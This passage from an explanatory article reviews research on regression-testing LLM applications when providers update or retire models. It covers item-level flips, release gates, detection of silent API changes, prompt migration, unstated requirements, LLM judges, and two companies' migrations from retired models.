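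They counted an item as reliably worse only if its share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was significant in Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts of correct answers. To allow for testing hundreds of items, they limited the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. An item that went from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 30 would normally qualify. As a check, they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. For every upgrade and benchmark, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

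The table gives the change in average accuracy (in points) and the percentage of items in each class. The remaining items showed no meaningful change.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Average | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 24.7 |
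| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 23.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 21.7 |

Average accuracy rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items still became reliably worse. These shares are probably higher than most applications would see, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often got an item right only some of the time. They also collected all of one model's answers before starting on the next, so a temporary serving fault could look like a difference between models. Shuffling the labels would not reveal it.

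Single runs measured these changes poorly. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 answers at random for each model and item. Only 87 of the 202 reliable losses across the nine comparisons were negative flips in this sample. The sample had 175 negative flips in all, so about half were not reliable losses, and eight came from items that had reliably improved. A developer who ran everything once and then repeated only the flips would have missed more than half of the reliable losses.

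Whether a regression test fails could depend as much on the scoring rule as on the model. IFBench has a strict score for the reply exactly as the model wrote it and a loose score that ignores some formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Replies that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000, which explains almost all of the strict drop. The comment filter's developer needs strict scoring if the code accepts only the exact reply "toxic", but if it ignores capitals and punctuation, loose scoring is closer to what the site's readers will experience.

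These results partly rebut the claim that item-level tests are intractable. A developer can distinguish real changes on individual inputs from noise, although even 50 runs left up to a quarter of the items inconclusive. Xu and Wu's average token counts imply a total of about 230 million tokens. The comment filter would need far fewer, since running 300 comments 50 times on each of two models takes 30,000 calls with one-word replies. The developer would have to collect the old model's answers before the provider retires that model.

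But Ma and colleagues objected mainly to the number of failures, and Xu and Wu's results support that objection. Every upgrade made some items reliably worse on every benchmark, so a rule that allowed no such losses would have blocked all three. Item-level tests seem more useful for diagnosis. A developer who knows which 30 comments got worse can much more easily see whether they have something in common and should form a slice.

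### Losses within a subject

Some of these losses are concentrated in particular subjects. In Xu and Wu's data, accuracy on the 57 medicine questions fell by 3.2 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while the SuperGPQA average rose by 2.3 points. Accuracy on military science fell by 27.5 points, but that subject had only four questions. Fifty runs measure accuracy on those four questions well but provide little evidence about the subject as a whole.

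Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used more questions per subject, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. The models were small and open-weight, and each answered every question ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. To decide whether accuracy on a question had changed, Cacioli borrowed an index from clinical psychology that divides the change by its measurement error.

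Llama gained in three subjects but lost in physics, where it had about two reliable gains for every three reliable losses. Qwen also gained in three subjects but lost in law, where it had four gains for every five losses. A law firm that chose Qwen 3 for its higher average would have got a model that was probably worse at law questions.

The pattern by subject was statistically significant for both families but fairly weak, and some of Cacioli's counts should be treated with caution. For Llama, the paper gives both 426 and 591 as the number of reliably changed questions. For Qwen, the 254 losses did not exceed a chance limit of 299. Assigning each of the 560 changed questions a random direction would give almost exactly that limit, so the comparison seems to test whether losses outnumber gains, not whether the losses are real. Many of the losses must be real, since half of Qwen's changed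 questions moved by nine or more answers out of ten.

Cacioli also compared the ten-run results for Llama with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs missed 179 of 425 reliable changes, or 42%. Of the 329 changes they flagged, 83 were not reliable. Those 83 are 25% of the flagged changes and only about 5% of the unchanged questions, although Cacioli's abstract gives the 25% as a share of unchanged questions.

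### Requirements that allow no failures

Some requirements call for exact tests. If a program needs valid JSON (a structured text format that software can read), one malformed reply can stop it, even if the average score is high. A high average also doesn't make up for a reply that leaks private data. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, counts any accidental or deliberate breach of an organisation's data-handling rules as a privacy or security risk.

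Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, combine exact and statistical requirements. The developer lists what the model must do in a "production contract", groups the tests by risk, and sets a release gate for each group. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, 100% of the JSON must have the right format, and there must be no security violations. If a group fails its gate, the developer reviews the update before adopting it and may change the prompt or switch to a fallback.

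These gates compare the new model with a fixed standard, while Ma and colleagues' slice tests compare it with the old model. A 95% gate passes an update that lowers a group from 99% to 96% and fails one that raises a group from 92% to 94%, so a developer would want both comparisons.

In their own small trial, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output, entered them by hand into Anthropic's web interface, and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models. They describe their thresholds as intuitive. They found failures that an average could hide, such as Claude Sonnet 4 writing JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest an unannounced infrastructure change, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness is just as plausible.

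So few runs also cannot show that a model never breaks a rule. One violation is enough to fail the test, but after five clean runs the true violation rate could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper bound). Bringing that bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If code can check the rule, the application should also check every reply and reject or retry the bad ones. The check is ordinary software, so a classic regression test with a fixed expected output works for it. Security violations are harder to catch this way because code often cannot recognise them reliably.

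## Retesting prompts when the model changes

When a test fails after an update, the developer usually can't change the model but can still change the prompt. Ma and colleagues treat a model and its prompt as one unit, roughly equivalent to a model trained for that single task. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt. If the comment filter scores 92% with one prompt on one snapshot, that is weak evidence of how the same prompt will do on the next.

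Ma, Yang and Kästner want developers to track the versions of both prompts and models. They also want developers to keep old prompts, because an old prompt can become the best again after an update, as the instruction-last prompt did on their GitHub data.

A useful record for the comment filter would include the exact prompt, the snapshot, the settings, the date and the model's answer to every test comment. If the code uses an alias, the date helps the developer work out which snapshot produced those answers.

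### Noticing a change

The developer first has to notice a silent update or a serving fault. Rerunning the full tests every hour would be expensive, but two cheaper methods send the model very short prompts and look only at the first token (a word or part of a word) of its output.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x". Their method needs an API that returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its likeliest next tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because other users' requests share the same machines, so checking whether they are equal doesn't work. Chauvin and colleagues instead average each token's log-probability over several requests before and after a possible change, and calculate

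$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \bar a_i - \bar b_i \right|$$

Here *m* is the number of different tokens, and *ā<sub>i</sub>* and *b̄<sub>i</sub>* are the two averages for token *i*. They then shuffle the "before" and "after" labels many times. If very few shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Running the method once an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In tests on small open-weight models, it could detect a single extra training step on one example. Its main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter returned. OpenRouter is a gateway to models from many providers, and an endpoint is one model as served by one provider.

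Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers had no way to confirm most of the changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

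The second method needs only the text of the output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If the model's scores for two tokens differ by *d*, then at temperature *T* one is *e*<sup>*d*/*T*</sup> times as likely as the other. Suppose *T* is 0.01 and the two tokens are exactly tied, so each appears half the time. If a small change to the model puts one ahead by 0.05, it becomes *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times as likely as the other, which almost disappears. The same change would have no visible effect on the output for an ordinary prompt, where one token already leads by a wide margin.

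To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. They found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how much they spent on the search. They left out expensive endpoints, so the share may differ for the leading models.

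The method also can't work as designed with models such as GPT-6 Astra, which don't let developers lower the temperature. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, this method found eight changes. One matches the changelog of the provider Together AI. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model.

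An alarm from either method doesn't show that an application got worse. Both methods detect changes far too small to matter for a comment filter, and neither can distinguish a new model from new hardware. In one case, Chauvin and colleagues found that the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not. They attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. They recommend using alarms to trigger fuller tests.

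The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a model is stable. Ma, Yang and Kästner's live monitoring compared one set of 24 hourly requests with the next, so a fault that lasted an hour would have affected about one request and might not have raised an alarm.

### Choosing and revising a prompt

After an alarm or a deprecation notice, the developer reruns the tests with the current prompt on the new model and applies their chosen rule for deciding whether a score fell. If the filter passes, they record the result and stop. If it fails, the easiest repair is to try the stored prompts, which are already written. Testing eight prompts on 200 comments requires 1,600 one-word answers.

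The winning prompt's score will probably be too high. Suppose all eight prompts are really 90% accurate. With 200 comments, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the best of eight independent scores would be about 3 points too high on average. The actual bias would be smaller because the prompts are tested on the same comments.

If no stored prompt is good enough, the developer has to revise one, which makes the problem worse. A prompt rewritten until every failure disappears may work mainly on the comments it was tested on. The final test therefore needs comments that were not used to choose or revise the prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) split their examples this way in *What Prompts Don't Say*, a follow-up co-written by Kästner, with 15% for improving prompts, 35% for validation and 50% for the final test.

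### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

A comment filter's output is either right or wrong, but many applications write text that can be good in some ways and bad in others. Ma and colleagues left such tasks to future research and suggested testing properties of the output that matter to the developer. Yang and colleagues did this with 60 requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They collected the requirements from existing prompts and GPT-4o's suggestions, and human annotators helped select them. One travel requirement was to mention any visa rules for the destination.

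Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. A script or a language model checked every output against all 20. The language model's verdicts matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

The researchers compared three snapshots of GPT-4o and, separately, three versions of Llama 3 70B. Compliance got worse after an update for 22.9% of the combinations of prompt and requirement. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated, almost twice the share for stated requirements. The abstract describes unstated requirements as twice as likely to regress in general, but the reported figure is for these large drops. Between the May and August 2024 snapshots, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to meet a requirement that its output be easy to skim.

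Such losses are easy to miss, because a developer who never wrote down a requirement probably has no test for it. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

Stating every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem either. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. A few requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other formatting rules, but the models also neglected some that had no obvious conflict. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle long lists better.

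Yang and colleagues had more success when they used the requirement checks to improve the prompt. They started with prompts that stated 19 requirements and ran them on Llama 3.3. One program searched for the best set of requirements to state, which raised average accuracy by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Another used the checks to guide rewriting and gained 5.8 points. Neither program gained a full point on the travel task.

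They advise keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and checking all of them whenever the model or the prompt changes. The list can then stay the same while the prompt states only what the current model needs. This fits well with slices, since slices divide the inputs and requirements divide up what counts as a good output. If the comment filter also wrote a note to each person whose comment it hid, the developer could check whether the notes name the broken rule, separately for political arguments and personal insults.

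When the output is code, some of these checks can run it. *ReCatcher*, a tool by Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), compares two models on unit tests, code quality, running time and memory, using ten generated programs per task. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, correctness on the HumanEval+ benchmark improved by 4.2 points, but missing imports or declarations became 10.7 points more common. From GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini, correctness rose again, but the programs ran significantly slower on 80% of the tasks. A developer who tested only for correctness would have missed both problems.

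### When a language model does the scoring

Checking free-form text often requires a second language model as a judge, and the judge also consists of a prompt and a model. If the provider updates the judge's model, the application's scores can change even though the application has not.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured this for LLM judges that grade search results from 0 to 3. They kept two prompts fixed while changing the model, and compared the grades with human ones. With the first prompt, UMBRELA, the model grades a passage directly. With the second, EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers each of a set of questions about the search query, and the ratings are converted into a grade.

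The table shows two of the updates. Accuracy is the percentage of grades that exactly match the human grade, on test collections from 2019 and 2020. The last column gives negative flips for both collections together.

| Update | Prompt | Accuracy, 2019 | Accuracy, 2020 | Negative flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 55.8 to 35.6 | 60.3 to 38.7 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 39.0 to 45.1 | 50.4 to 51.4 | 11.5 |
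| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 42.7 to 47.6 | 44.2 to 53.3 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 44.8 to 52.2 | 52.9 to 54.1 | 11.5 |

The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right. Accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points, and losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered it by only about 16. GPT-5 Mini therefore missed nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right with UMBRELA, and about a quarter of those it got right with EXAM.

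With the Gemini update, EXAM had more than twice as many negative flips as UMBRELA, so neither prompt is safer in general. This is stronger evidence than Ma and colleagues had for testing the prompt and model together, because it comes from much more data and from recent models.

The smallest change the researchers highlight is the 2.3% negative flip rate from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash with UMBRELA. Some of those flips may be noise. Three repeated runs of each Gemini Flash model gave almost identical average accuracy, but the averages don't show how many individual grades changed between runs.

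The two prompts also failed in different ways, so a revision that fixed one might not help the other. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the regressions within the Gemini Flash family, and checked 50 of its classifications by hand. The most common fault with UMBRELA was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31%), while with EXAM it was grading slightly relevant passages as completely irrelevant (33%).

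### Two companies' experience with retired models

Two companies have described replacing a retired model in a working product, and they came to different conclusions about rewriting prompts. Each company's own staff wrote its account, which covers only that company's software.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes model changes at Tursio, where the authors work. Tursio's search product turns questions into database queries. The company built it on GPT-4-32k and later had to move it to GPT-4.5-preview and then to GPT-4.1. With the old prompts, the product passed 100% of its regression tests on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. Even these small drops broke the company's automated build and testing process.

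Many of the failures came from instructions the old prompts had left implicit. GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date for questions about a trend "over time". Both newer models sometimes invented column names, and GPT-4.5-preview added messages the software couldn't read. The team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, and some grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

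Tripathi and colleagues also built a set of 110 questions from customers' past use to test future models. Their procedure is to run these questions on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then run the ordinary regression tests, and if any fail, they add questions and start again. The first migration took a couple of months, and they say this procedure reduces the work to a couple of weeks, which would help a lot when a provider gives only 60 days' notice. But they don't report a final test on questions that weren't used in the rewriting, so the 100% may overstate how well the new prompts work for customers.

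In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), Casey, Roberts and colleagues describe having to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a Verint Systems question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They first ruled out models that failed the company's vetting or could not reliably produce the required format. They then compared the rest with Claude 3 Haiku on correctness, refusals, speed and style, and chose among the remaining models by price and regional availability.

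Casey and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers were correct, and checked its judgments against human grading. The judge accepted an estimated 38% of wrong answers on an internal test set and 10% on HotpotQA, a public set of questions, but these estimates come from only 14 and 8 wrong answers respectively. The team included this uncertainty in their comparisons, which is better than trusting the judge's raw scores. However, their formula assumes that each answer had a 50% chance of being correct before it was judged. This pulls every model's estimated accuracy towards 50%, so the direction of a difference is more reliable than its size.

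The old prompt transferred well to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which beat Claude 3 Haiku by an estimated 4.9 points on the internal set and 4.8 points on HotpotQA. Qwen3-32B beat Haiku by 9.8 and 6.4 points after the team added examples of the correct format to its prompt. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involve files.

The team then tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite by hand, with Amazon's prompt optimiser, and with DSPy, a toolkit that searches for better prompts automatically. The table gives the estimated change in correctness from the old prompt, in points, with 90% intervals in brackets.

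| Revised prompt | Internal set | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| By hand, with quoted evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |
| Amazon's optimiser | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| DSPy, scored by word overlap | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| DSPy, scored by the judge | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |

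Only the DSPy prompts clearly helped on the internal set, partly because the model declined to answer more often. They did not clearly help on HotpotQA, even though DSPy had used part of that dataset to create them. If the team had tested only on the internal set, they might have adopted a prompt that was no better in general. Both test sets were small and in English, so the team could also have missed a modest improvement.

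The two companies' results may differ partly because their software has different requirements. One wrong column name can ruin a database query, while a question-answering service can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Verint also had to change the prompt for Qwen3-32B when the output format mattered. A developer replacing a model should probably try the old prompt first and rewrite it only for the tests that fail.
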